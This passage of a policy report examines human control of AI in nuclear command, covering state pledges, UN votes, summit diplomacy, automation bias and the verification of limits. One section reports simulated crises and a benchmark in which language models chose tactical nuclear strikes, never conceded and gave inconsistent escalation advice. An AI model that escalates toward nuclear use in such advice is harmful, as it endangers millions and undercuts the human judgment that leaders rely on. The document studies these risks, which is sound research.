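| Russia | Against | Human judgment has a "decisive role" (2026) |
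| China | Abstained | The decision to use nuclear weapons, with the United States (2024) |
| India | Abstained | Human judgement and oversight in military AI generally (2025) |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The same actions, by endorsing the Seoul statement (2024) |
| Israel | Against | No specific pledge; does not confirm having nuclear weapons |
| North Korea | Against | No specific pledge; 2022 law provides for "automatic" retaliation |

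A government's vote on the resolution is a poor guide to what it is prepared to say about its own forces. The three governments that first made the broad promise voted no. Pakistan, which later endorsed similar words, abstained, and so did India, which has made no specific promise.

### How the pledges spread

Supporters of this approach can point to steps taken without a treaty. The three Western states made their promise in 2022. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said that Washington would welcome the same statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China joined a narrower statement six months later, and Russia published its own formula in 2026. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general writing for the Arms Control Association in 2025, cited the Lima agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus that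 AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. The UN had no agenda item on the subject until December 2025.

It is unclear whether the invitation caused the later statements. China and Russia may have had their own reasons, and they gave up little by making the promises if they never meant to automate a launch.

The United States also tried and failed to get a wider group of governments to adopt the broad promise. The first version of its political declaration on military AI, in February 2023, repeated the 2022 sentence almost word for word. The November 2023 version, which other governments then endorsed, has no nuclear clause, apparently because of the objections from non-nuclear states that Su and colleagues report.

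This episode gives the nuclear-armed states an argument for working among themselves. Some non-nuclear states dislike any text that regulates how a government would use nuclear weapons, because they want nobody to use them, and the nuclear-armed states don't face this objection from one another. But about sixty countries, most of them without nuclear weapons, endorsed much the same words in Seoul the next year, which limits the argument. Among the P5, the promise has become narrower each time a rival of the West has joined. The pledge by the United States, Britain and France included the actions that inform a decision. The statement with China covers only the decision, and the phrase Kimball quotes from Russia's formula omits the word "control".

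### Washington and Beijing

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the results. The two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange in the dialogue is due in November.

The list does not define an AI incident or mention nuclear weapons in connection with AI, so the channel might carry news of a cyberattack by a commercial model, a fault in a warning system, or both. The list also does not name the agencies that would run the channel, and a foreign ministry and a military duty centre would be useful in different emergencies. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This may do more for the nuclear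 problem, because officers who receive a strange warning would presumably turn to their own line first.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, along with Vladimir Putin. The day before, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) set out what a productive summit could deliver. Isabelle Williams, a director at this American non-profit, hoped all three countries would commit to meaningful human control over nuclear use and agree on senior-level channels for discussing AI and nuclear risk. She also proposed that each state regularly review its own nuclear systems for such risks, and that the United States and China improve their crisis communication and start talks on notifying each other of missile tests.

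The three leaders released a four-point declaration. The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI, human control or missile notifications. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that it gave no time frame for the dialogue. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply. Of the items on Williams's list, the summit produced a start on dialogue and little else in writing.

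Trump and Xi also discussed AI. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave several versions of what they had agreed, which Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

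Of these three versions, only the first would clearly cover a drone choosing a target. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, since an officer who watches a screen is involved in some sense. All three would cover a nuclear launch, so Bessent's account supports the narrow norm against automatic launch, but it doesn't specifically address warning systems or the advice a leader receives.

A written text could settle which version of the agreement the US and Chinese presidents meant. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, a Voice of America report of November 2026, found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) China's account of the meeting, which Catherine Thorbecke quotes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), said more generally that the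 two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

The summit therefore produced a written promise about nuclear risks that did not mention AI. There was also an oral promise about military AI, but it made no explicit mention of nuclear weapons. The Lima statement of 2024 is still the only joint statement by an American and a Chinese president that addresses both AI and nuclear weapons.

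### The P5 in private

Russia's argument that the five should talk first would be more convincing if there were public evidence that they had discussed AI. Officials from the five met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). France, which chairs the process, had said in April that it would urge the group to discuss measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing material for bombs, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and strategic stability. That list did not include AI, though the five may have discussed it as part of strategic risks or strategic stability. By November, none of them had publicly described the talks.

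The process has other weaknesses. The sessions are infrequent, and heads of state have never taken part. Deputy ministers attend some sessions and technical experts attend others. The experts may be better able to discuss software, but they cannot commit their governments to much.

Poor relations can also spoil such talks quickly. In the same week, the US assistant secretary for arms control, Christopher Yeaw, used a public presentation at the UN to accuse China of a secret nuclear test in 2020 and repeat older accusations against Russia. Several diplomats called it "confrontational". In May, the three Western members had proposed talks among the five on monitoring nuclear tests. After Yeaw's speech, the Arms Control Association judged the prospects of those talks murky.

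Secrecy lets a Chinese official admit a worry about a warning radar to four counterparts without the press reporting it. But it also prevents outsiders from judging the results, and sometimes from establishing what one side proposed. CNN reported in October that China had suggested that the two countries visit each other's nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such suggestion.

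### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. It wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

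Thirteen months earlier, Britain had voted against a UN demand for human control of nuclear command, and even against putting the subject on the agenda. The two positions can be reconciled. Britain had already accepted human control of its own nuclear weapons, so it presumably objected to the text and the forum. The Compact would also cover AI in general, where Britain has much less to keep secret.

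If applied to nuclear command, the Compact would go further than Resolution 80/23. The resolution calls only for states to share information voluntarily, whereas the Compact's headings include independent checks and disclosure of incidents. Britain seems very unlikely to invite independent checks of the software that serves its nuclear submarines. The Compact will most likely leave out nuclear weapons or cover them in a single sentence.

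Even one sentence from the G20 could be useful, because the group includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states (all but Pakistan, Israel and North Korea) as well as Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia, which sponsored the UN resolution. Agreement would be difficult, though. Of the group's nineteen member countries, six voted for the UN text in committee, five voted against and eight abstained. The G20 works by consensus and deals mainly with economics, so any government that disliked a nuclear clause could object to it as off-topic. Britain could test whether the group would agree, with little effort, by proposing its own 2022 wording. If Britain did not, people would reasonably ask why a principle suitable for all other AI should not apply to AI in nuclear command and control.

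### Proposals from American and Chinese experts

Some of the work on a US-Chinese understanding happens outside government. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* presents proposals by Sisson and other American and Chinese members. Diplomats call such dialogues "Track II". The participants are well connected but do not speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas that an official could not raise without seeming to make an official offer.

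In September 2026, the month of Xi's visit, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presented an American and a Chinese author's views on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Starting from uses is more practical than starting from the technology, because two governments can agree that no program may choose a nuclear target even if they disagree on what counts as a high-risk model, and their agreement still applies when the models change. But agreeing on uses is also harder politically, as the scores from Puscas's workshop suggest.

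Joint authorship also matters because much of the literature on AI in nuclear command consists of American and European ideas about what China should accept, as in the Institute for Security and Technology's project. A Chinese co-author's support is some evidence that a proposal won't look like a trap to China, but an official on each side still has to adopt it.

### How much small groups can deliver

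The best argument for small groups is that they make it easier for governments to trade assurances and concessions. In a closed room, an American official could tell a counterpart that no AI program connects the warning sensors to the launch crews, and ask for the same assurance in return. If the answer was evasive, the American could end the exchange. Neither official would start this exchange in front of 190 other delegations, most of which have nothing to offer. Two governments can also tailor a deal to their own fears. The United States, for instance, could limit its tracking of Chinese missile launchers in return for Chinese openness about new warning systems.

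There is little public evidence that such a trade has happened on AI. The pledges so far are parallel statements of what each government says it already does, and none obliges a government to tell another anything about its software. Secret exchanges may have taken place, but on the public record the main advantage of small groups is plausible but untested. A more modest advantage is that they can produce commitments from nuclear-armed states, though larger forums can too. The P5 states made their main commitments on AI and nuclear use in national statements or small groups, while Pakistan made its own by endorsing the Seoul statement along with dozens of other countries.

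States can do some of the best work without a partner. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) offers policymakers five principles for bringing AI into their own nuclear forces, the first being that humans remain the most essential element of command and control. The reviews that the Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends are also national. A government that finds a dangerous connection in its own network can remove it the same week without waiting for its rivals, and this makes everyone safer. However, its rivals will not know that they are safer and may go on preparing for the worst.

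Small groups leave out states whose mistakes could be just as deadly. The P5 process excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, though these states could form groups of their own. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine nuclear-armed states, only a handful are rivals that might plausibly fight a nuclear war, such as the United States and Russia, the United States and China, or India and Pakistan. Missile notification agreements have spread pair by pair. The United States and Russia have one, as do Russia and China, but the United States and China still do not. Agreements between pairs can therefore add up over time, though gaps tend to remain where relations are worst.

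The more serious weakness of these talks is that they need each government's consent to continue, so one government can use them as leverage in a different dispute. In July 2024 China suspended its arms control consultations with the United States in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. Russia has insisted that American support for Ukraine change before there is further progress on nuclear risks. No single state can cancel a UN debate in this way, but any state can stay silent during one, so holding the debate does not guarantee an exchange between the nuclear-armed states.

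The Lima statement came four months after China suspended the consultations, so leaders can evidently agree on a sentence while their officials are not talking. But a sentence cannot settle which systems it covers, who calls whom after a false alarm, or what either side may ask the other to show. Officials need years of regular meetings to work out those details, and governments tend to cancel such meetings first.

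A government could take both routes with little effort. China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States could answer most of the UN's request for published policies by resubmitting statements they have already made. Trump and Xi could put in writing which of Bessent's three versions they agreed on, and add an explicit reference to nuclear weapons.

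## Whether "human control" is precise enough to be a rule

Supporters of UN norms, of a binding limit and of national pledges all rely on the phrase "human control". Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having promised it in some form. But that count treats quite different statements as the same promise, and Su and colleagues found that no state has fully explained which actions must stay under human control. How much the phrase forbids depends on its exact wording and on what the person in control can see and do.

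### Three formulas compared

In Lima in 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping called for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Western wording of 2022 covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" such a decision. UN Resolution 80/23 calls for human control and oversight of NC3 systems themselves. It also calls on nuclear-weapon states to affirm that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

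No government has published a detailed interpretation of any of them. On a plausible reading, they would permit the following:

| Step | Lima wording | Western wording | UN wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software may detect an attack and alert the leader with nobody checking | Software may detect an attack, but a person must confirm the alert if that step is "critical" | Software may detect an attack under supervision, but perhaps not call leaders to a launch conference by itself |
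| Analysis | Software may write the whole assessment | Software may sort and summarise, but a person must make the critical judgements | Software may write the assessment if people supervise it |
| Drafting options | Software may write and rank the list, and leave options out | Software may suggest options, but a person must settle the list | Software may draft under supervision, but perhaps not propose a strike unprompted |
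| Authorisation | A person must decide | A person must decide | A person must decide, and software must not start the process |
| Transmission | Software may send the order and fire the missiles | People must carry out or approve the critical steps | Software may send orders if people supervise it |

The Western wording is the strictest for most steps, but only if "critical" is read broadly. A government could call confirming an alert critical and sorting satellite images routine, even though the sorting determines which alerts anyone gets to confirm. The United States has since dropped the words "all actions critical to". In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, which Kimball quoted in his July speech for the Arms Control Association, it promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The new wording could mean that a person must take part in every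 step, or that one person somewhere in the process is enough.

The UN wording has the widest scope, but "oversight" could mean little more than watching a screen. Governments also disagree about what they would oversee. According to Su and colleagues, NC3 in China refers mainly to the software of technical command systems, while the American definition is much broader.

None of the three formulas specifies when a person must decide. A leader could switch on an automatic retaliation system in peacetime and claim that a human had made the decision. To rule this out, a text would have to require a person to approve each use of nuclear weapons after the event that prompts it.

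The options a president chooses from are also largely settled in advance. US Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate, check and select nuclear targets, and the defence secretary approves the plans. If software helped pick those targets, the president could still satisfy the Lima wording by choosing one of the resulting plans.

Diplomats have been trying to define human control over conventional autonomous weapons since 2014. Su and colleagues report that participants in those talks generally agree that control means a person's ability to intervene, but governments want to settle the details themselves. Britain says the right degree of involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The United States mostly avoids the word "control" and speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement".

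### How likely an alarm is to be real

A person can approve or reject an alarm without having any good way to judge it. An illustrative calculation with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a program examines every suspicious heat source that satellites detect and classifies it as an attack or as harmless. It catches 99% of real attacks, and it raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 10,000. Before the program looks, the chance that any given event is a nuclear attack is one in 10 million. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real by dividing the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

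(0.99 × 0.0000001) / (0.99 × 0.0000001 + 0.0001 × 0.9999999) ≈ 0.001

The program classifies 99.99% of events correctly, but only about one in a thousand of its alarms is real because attacks are so rare. Out of 10 million events, about one is an attack, while the harmless ones set off about 1,000 false alarms.

An officer might see only the program's message, "missile attack, high confidence". Knowing that most alarms are false, the officer rejects nine out of ten at random. This stops about 900 of the 1,000 false alarms, but it would also stop a real one nine times out of ten. Of the alarms that get through, still only one in a thousand is real. The officer's vote can prevent a launch, but the officer has little control because nothing on the screen helps to tell a false alarm from a real one.

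A second source of information gives the officer a reason to pass on some alarms and reject others. Suppose a radar also catches 99% of attacks, gives a false alarm for one harmless event in 1,000, and makes its mistakes independently of the satellites. If the radar also reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real rises from 0.1% to just under 50%. If the radar shows nothing, the chance falls to about one in 100,000.

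A program could also do this arithmetic, probably faster. But if it merges satellite and radar data into a single score, the officer again has only one number to judge and cannot tell whether the two sensors agreed or one dominated the score.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If a severe crisis raised the chance that an event was an attack from one in 10 million to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same program would be real about 91% of the time, even without radar. Someone has to judge how severe the crisis is, and a program has few past nuclear crises to learn from.

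In 1983 Stanislav Petrov could weigh an alert against a radar that showed nothing and his own idea of how a war would start. Doing so meant departing from procedure, which, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, required him to report the alert up the chain of command at once.

### People under pressure

People advised by a computer often fail to use the other information they have. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave participants a simulated flight task and gave some of them the help of a very reliable but imperfect computer. Those with the computer missed events that it failed to point out, and participants without it did better at monitoring. Those with the computer also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

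Experience with AI also seems to affect how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This is a reason to train officers thoroughly, since a short introduction to a new tool might increase over-reliance.

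Neither study tested nuclear crews, who train for years and know the consequences of a mistake. Saltini warns that operators may also trust a system too little. An officer who has seen 999 false alarms could easily dismiss the thousandth alarm even if it is real. Players in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise also tended towards distrust. Automation bias is a risk, but nobody has publicly measured how strong it would be in a nuclear command centre.

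Time pressure probably makes over-reliance worse. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI argues that "human on the loop" supervision, in which a system acts by itself unless a person steps in, turns into "rubber-stamping" under realistic conditions. Adding information is not a simple remedy, because AI could overwhelm leaders with it in a crisis and amplify their blind spots, as Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*.

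However, the present arrangement is a low standard for comparison. A US president has only minutes to choose between plans for nuclear war, perhaps after being woken up. The New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a decision-support tool could help a president compare the likely damage from different strikes more carefully than is possible today. A tool that displayed the radar reading separately and gave the odds of a false alarm would increase the president's control. The same software could reduce that control if it showed only a recommendation. None of the three formulas distinguishes between these designs.

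### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also tested how language models behave in nuclear crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran the early five-model exercise that Saltini cites. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now far out of date.

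In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action was replaced was told it was an accident.

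Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a simulated accident worsened a move that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seemed restrained in a test without a deadline might behave very differently with only minutes to decide, which is when a leader would be most likely to need it.

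Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used a simpler method on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and produced 9,514 prompts by varying the country the model was advising and some of the wording. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

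The models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their answers. Threats were far more common, and the combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. This share averaged 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may reflect the countries' real doctrines. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response raised the share by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

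The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asked once would see only one of these answers, so whether a nuclear threat appeared on the president's list could be partly a matter of chance. The president would still make the decision, which would satisfy the Lima wording. Greater consistency does not guarantee restraint either, since Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

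The two studies give very different impressions of how readily models use nuclear weapons, probably because they were designed differently. Payne's models played ambitious leaders over many turns against an opponent who retaliated, while the models in the larger study answered single multiple-choice questions. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, so the fixed options had sometimes left out the answer they would have given.

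The two studies show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, an added sentence or a second attempt, which a leader who receives only the advice cannot notice. They should not be read as forecasts of what a military system would do, because newer models have replaced most of those tested, a military would add its own instructions and data, and neither study put a person in charge of the final decision.

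### Agreeing on a vague phrase

There is a respectable case for vague wording. Biden and Xi could agree on one sentence in Lima because neither had to say what software his forces used. A precise text might have required China to limit the use of generative AI in informing commanders, and the United States to reveal which parts of its warning network use machine learning. It would also have become outdated quickly. In his 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, the retired general Jack Shanahan called the agreement an important beginning, but only an opening move. Vague standards also work well in ordinary law, which requires drivers to take "reasonable care" without listing every careless act.

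The reply is that rivals who agree on a phrase like "human control" have not agreed to any real limit. Courts have given "reasonable care" a usable meaning by applying it to thousands of accidents. No court applies "human control" to nuclear command systems, and governments keep the relevant facts secret, so each government can claim to comply whatever it builds.

A vague phrase also leaves room for a government to change its mind. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's Strategic Rocket Forces said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because Russia had not yet fully studied the technology. His statement is consistent both with human judgment having a "decisive role", as Russia later put it, and with automating more of the process once the studies are finished. According to Su and colleagues, Russia has even argued that it is too early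 to discuss rules for AI because states lack a common understanding. Russia is thus using the vagueness that made the first promises possible to argue against going further.

"Nothing" is an exaggeration, because a government that openly gave a machine the power to decide on a launch would break the Lima promise under any reading, and others could say so. But the reply is largely right about the steps before a decision. Four days before the Lima meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warned that none of the main international efforts dealt adequately with decision-support systems, and the Lima sentence did not change that.

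The argument for vague wording depends on more precise agreements following it. So far, the wording has become less precise. When the American and Chinese presidents next discussed the subject, two years after Lima, they reached an oral understanding that the US treasury secretary described in three different ways.

### From a phrase to instructions

One option is to state what people must do at each step instead of defining human control in general. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) describes the task as turning "a broad political principle into operational safeguards". Su and colleagues suggest that governments discuss human control over nuclear functions separately from the debate about conventional autonomous weapons.

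They also point to a UN summary of that debate, which lists what states think an operator needs. The operator should know enough about the system's capabilities and the situation, and be able to limit the system's tasks, change its mission, and interrupt it or switch it off. In the warning example, the officer would have to know the program's false-alarm rate and see the radar reading separately.

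Su and colleagues suggest a nuclear fail-safe similar to the commitment major technology companies made in Seoul in 2024, which people have described as a kill switch for dangerous models. An off switch clearly makes sense for a program that could move or launch weapons. It is harder to apply to a warning program, because switching one off during a suspected attack could leave commanders blind. A rule would therefore also have to require an older system to keep running alongside it.

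Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thinks the greatest danger may lie outside the launch decision. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), a speech he gave on 11 September, he argued that AI could do more harm by speeding up decisions, "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly taking actions on people's behalf. He also returned to US doctrine's distinction between nuclear command and control, the exercise of authority, and NC3, the equipment and procedures that carry it out. AI can affect both, in different ways.

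In his 2025 article, he argued that American leaders should, at a minimum, require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is much easier to follow than "maintain human control", because a document either has a disclosure label or does not. The rule would still miss some uses, since an analyst might use a chatbot for an ordinary report that later feeds into nuclear planning without any mention of AI. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional networks are connected to them or could be.

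Governments could look for such hidden routes in national "fail-safe" reviews, like the one the United States carried out in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative recommends these reviews, most fully in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*.

A rule based on these ideas might require an officer to compare each alert with a source the warning program has not processed, before the alert reaches the president. Another might require planners to write their own list of options before they see the software's. A military could train people to follow both rules and discipline those who did not, though whether other countries could verify compliance is a separate problem.

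Such rules reduce the time available for a decision. By Blair's timeline, the president might have two minutes to decide instead of seven if nobody could alert the president before ground radars had confirmed an attack. A government that wants to be able to fire its missiles before incoming warheads land therefore has a strong reason to accept a weaker form of human control.

Su and colleagues find that states with prompt-launch policies seem to be holding on to them more firmly, despite long expert debate about the dangers. They also see a possible opening for diplomacy, because governments that would not give up prompt launch for other reasons may be uneasy about launching on a warning from AI.

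## Whether a limit on AI in nuclear command could be verified

Two rival governments could agree that an officer must compare every missile alert with a second, independent source, but neither would have an obvious way to check whether the other's officers did so. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades learning how to verify limits on missiles. No two governments are publicly known to have verified a limit on the software in a nuclear command centre, and some experts think doing so is impossible.

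### Why software is harder to check than missiles

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can photograph a missile silo during the months it takes to dig, but they cannot photograph a program. The paper argues that on-site inspections would not help much either, because nobody can tell what a computer is doing without viewing the code running on it, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose.

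Nuclear inspectors have verified treaty limits by measuring something physical. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same. Inspectors told them apart by using a detector to measure the neutrons their different warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this example with AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Researchers can't yet examine the inside of a neural network and produce evidence about its behaviour that all experts would accept. An inspector with full access to a warning program might see millions of numbers and still not know how it would react to an unusual radar track.

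A government could also break a limit on AI by loading a different program as soon as the inspectors left, as Mittelsteadt (2021) points out in *AI Verification*. Breaking a limit on missiles would take longer, because the government would have to build them.

It isn't clear which computers to inspect, because AI in the conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems that Shanahan listed in his article for the Arms Control Association can also influence a nuclear decision. Inspectors who traced the data back through these systems would see many of a state's most closely guarded secrets. They might also introduce malicious software. Wehsener and colleagues recall Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 even though the computers there had no connection to outside networks.

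Biological weapons may be a closer parallel to AI than missiles are. Fujimoto and Benz note that states have negotiated for decades without agreeing on a way to verify compliance with the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, partly because private companies do much of the research and most of the technology has peaceful uses. Both are also true of AI. The convention also shows that states sometimes accept a ban they cannot verify.

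### The trade-off between openness and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that arms control deals are hard to reach because inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war. It finds the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. In the paper's model, if this openness had no other effect, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

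Iraq is their clearest example. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, but Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. That office also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors could not investigate them without learning how Saddam could be attacked. The CIA had reportedly used earlier inspections to contact people plotting against him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but the two sides never found a level of inspection both could accept.

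This problem is especially acute in nuclear command. Inspecting the code to see whether a program can start a launch could also expose the links and procedures an enemy would need to attack to prevent one.

Coe and Vaynman's argument comes down to two conditions. Let *p* be the chance that monitoring catches a cheat.

- **Transparency:** *p* ≥ *T*, where *T* is the lowest chance of getting caught that still deters cheating.
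- **Security:** *p* ≤ *S*, where *S* is the highest chance that monitoring can reach before it reveals so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

A deal is possible only if *T* ≤ *S*.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a limit on missiles can meet both conditions while a limit on AI does not. Suppose a state gains 30 points of military advantage if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if its rival catches it. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating has no expected benefit once *p* × 20 is at least (1 − *p*) × 30, so the threshold *T* is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%.

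Finding *S* starts with what the rival can detect from outside, using satellites and spies. Detecting anything more requires inspections, which expose secrets. In this example, the rival would abandon the deal and exploit those secrets once they were worth more than 10 points to it.

| | Missile limit | Limit on AI in NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection needed to deter cheating (*T*) | 60% | 60% |
| Detection from outside | 40% | 5% |
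| Value of the secrets exposed by each further 10 percentage points of detection | 2 points | 4 points |
| Extra detection before the secrets are worth 10 points | 50 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| Highest safe detection (*S*) | 90% | 30% |

Any level of monitoring between 60% and 90% would support the missile deal. For AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the inspected state could safely allow only half the detection that its rival needs, so no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

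Governments can change some of the numbers that determine this result. If each further 10 percentage points of detection exposed only 1.5 points' worth of secrets in NC3, *S* would rise to about 72% and a deal would become possible. Something similar happened with the INF Treaty. American negotiators first proposed inspecting any missile site at any time, then decided that the United States could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. They later proposed close monitoring of a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had resisted inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

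*T* can also rise while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. As computing power grows during the pause, a country that cheats makes progress faster, so its rival has less time to respond and must monitor it more closely. In one illustrative case, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months, or nearly 32 if monitoring takes half the resources. The model includes the resources monitoring takes but not the secrets it exposes, which would matter far more in nuclear command. But *T* could rise there for a similar reason. If better AI doubled the gain from undetected cheating to 60 points, *T* would rise from 60% to 75%.

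### What each method could show

Most recent research on checking AI agreements deals with very large models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually trust such checks, although many of the tools have yet to be built or properly tested. Their methods are designed for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, and they acknowledge that much smaller systems may be enough for narrow military uses.

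Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites can reliably find computing sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. A program that sorts heat sources or ranks a president's options would probably run on a smaller system. A command bunker also already has a large power supply, cooling and guards, so a few more computers would hardly stand out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, but this could miss AI that runs on ordinary processors, which are often slower.

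One idea from this research does carry over to nuclear command. Baker and colleagues split verification into checking that a state has described its declared systems truthfully and checking that it has no undeclared ones. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever violation is harder to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of spotting a lie about a declared system but only a 5% chance of finding an undeclared one, the state would not declare the system and would face a 5% risk of being caught.

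Declarations are the easiest place to start, but they are not enough on their own to verify a limit. The Future of Life Institute suggests that states also voluntarily audit the AI in their nuclear command, control and communications systems, but the auditors would presumably work for the government being audited, and rival states would see a summary at most.

**Documents on testing and procedure** would give rivals more to check. A government could hand over test reports, operating manuals and training schedules, and foreign experts could look for contradictions. Forging a consistent set over several years is harder than writing one false declaration. But the most informative pages would also be the most dangerous to share. A report on when a program gives false alarms, for example, would show an enemy how to cause one. Manuals describe what officers should do, but officers may act differently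 in a crisis.

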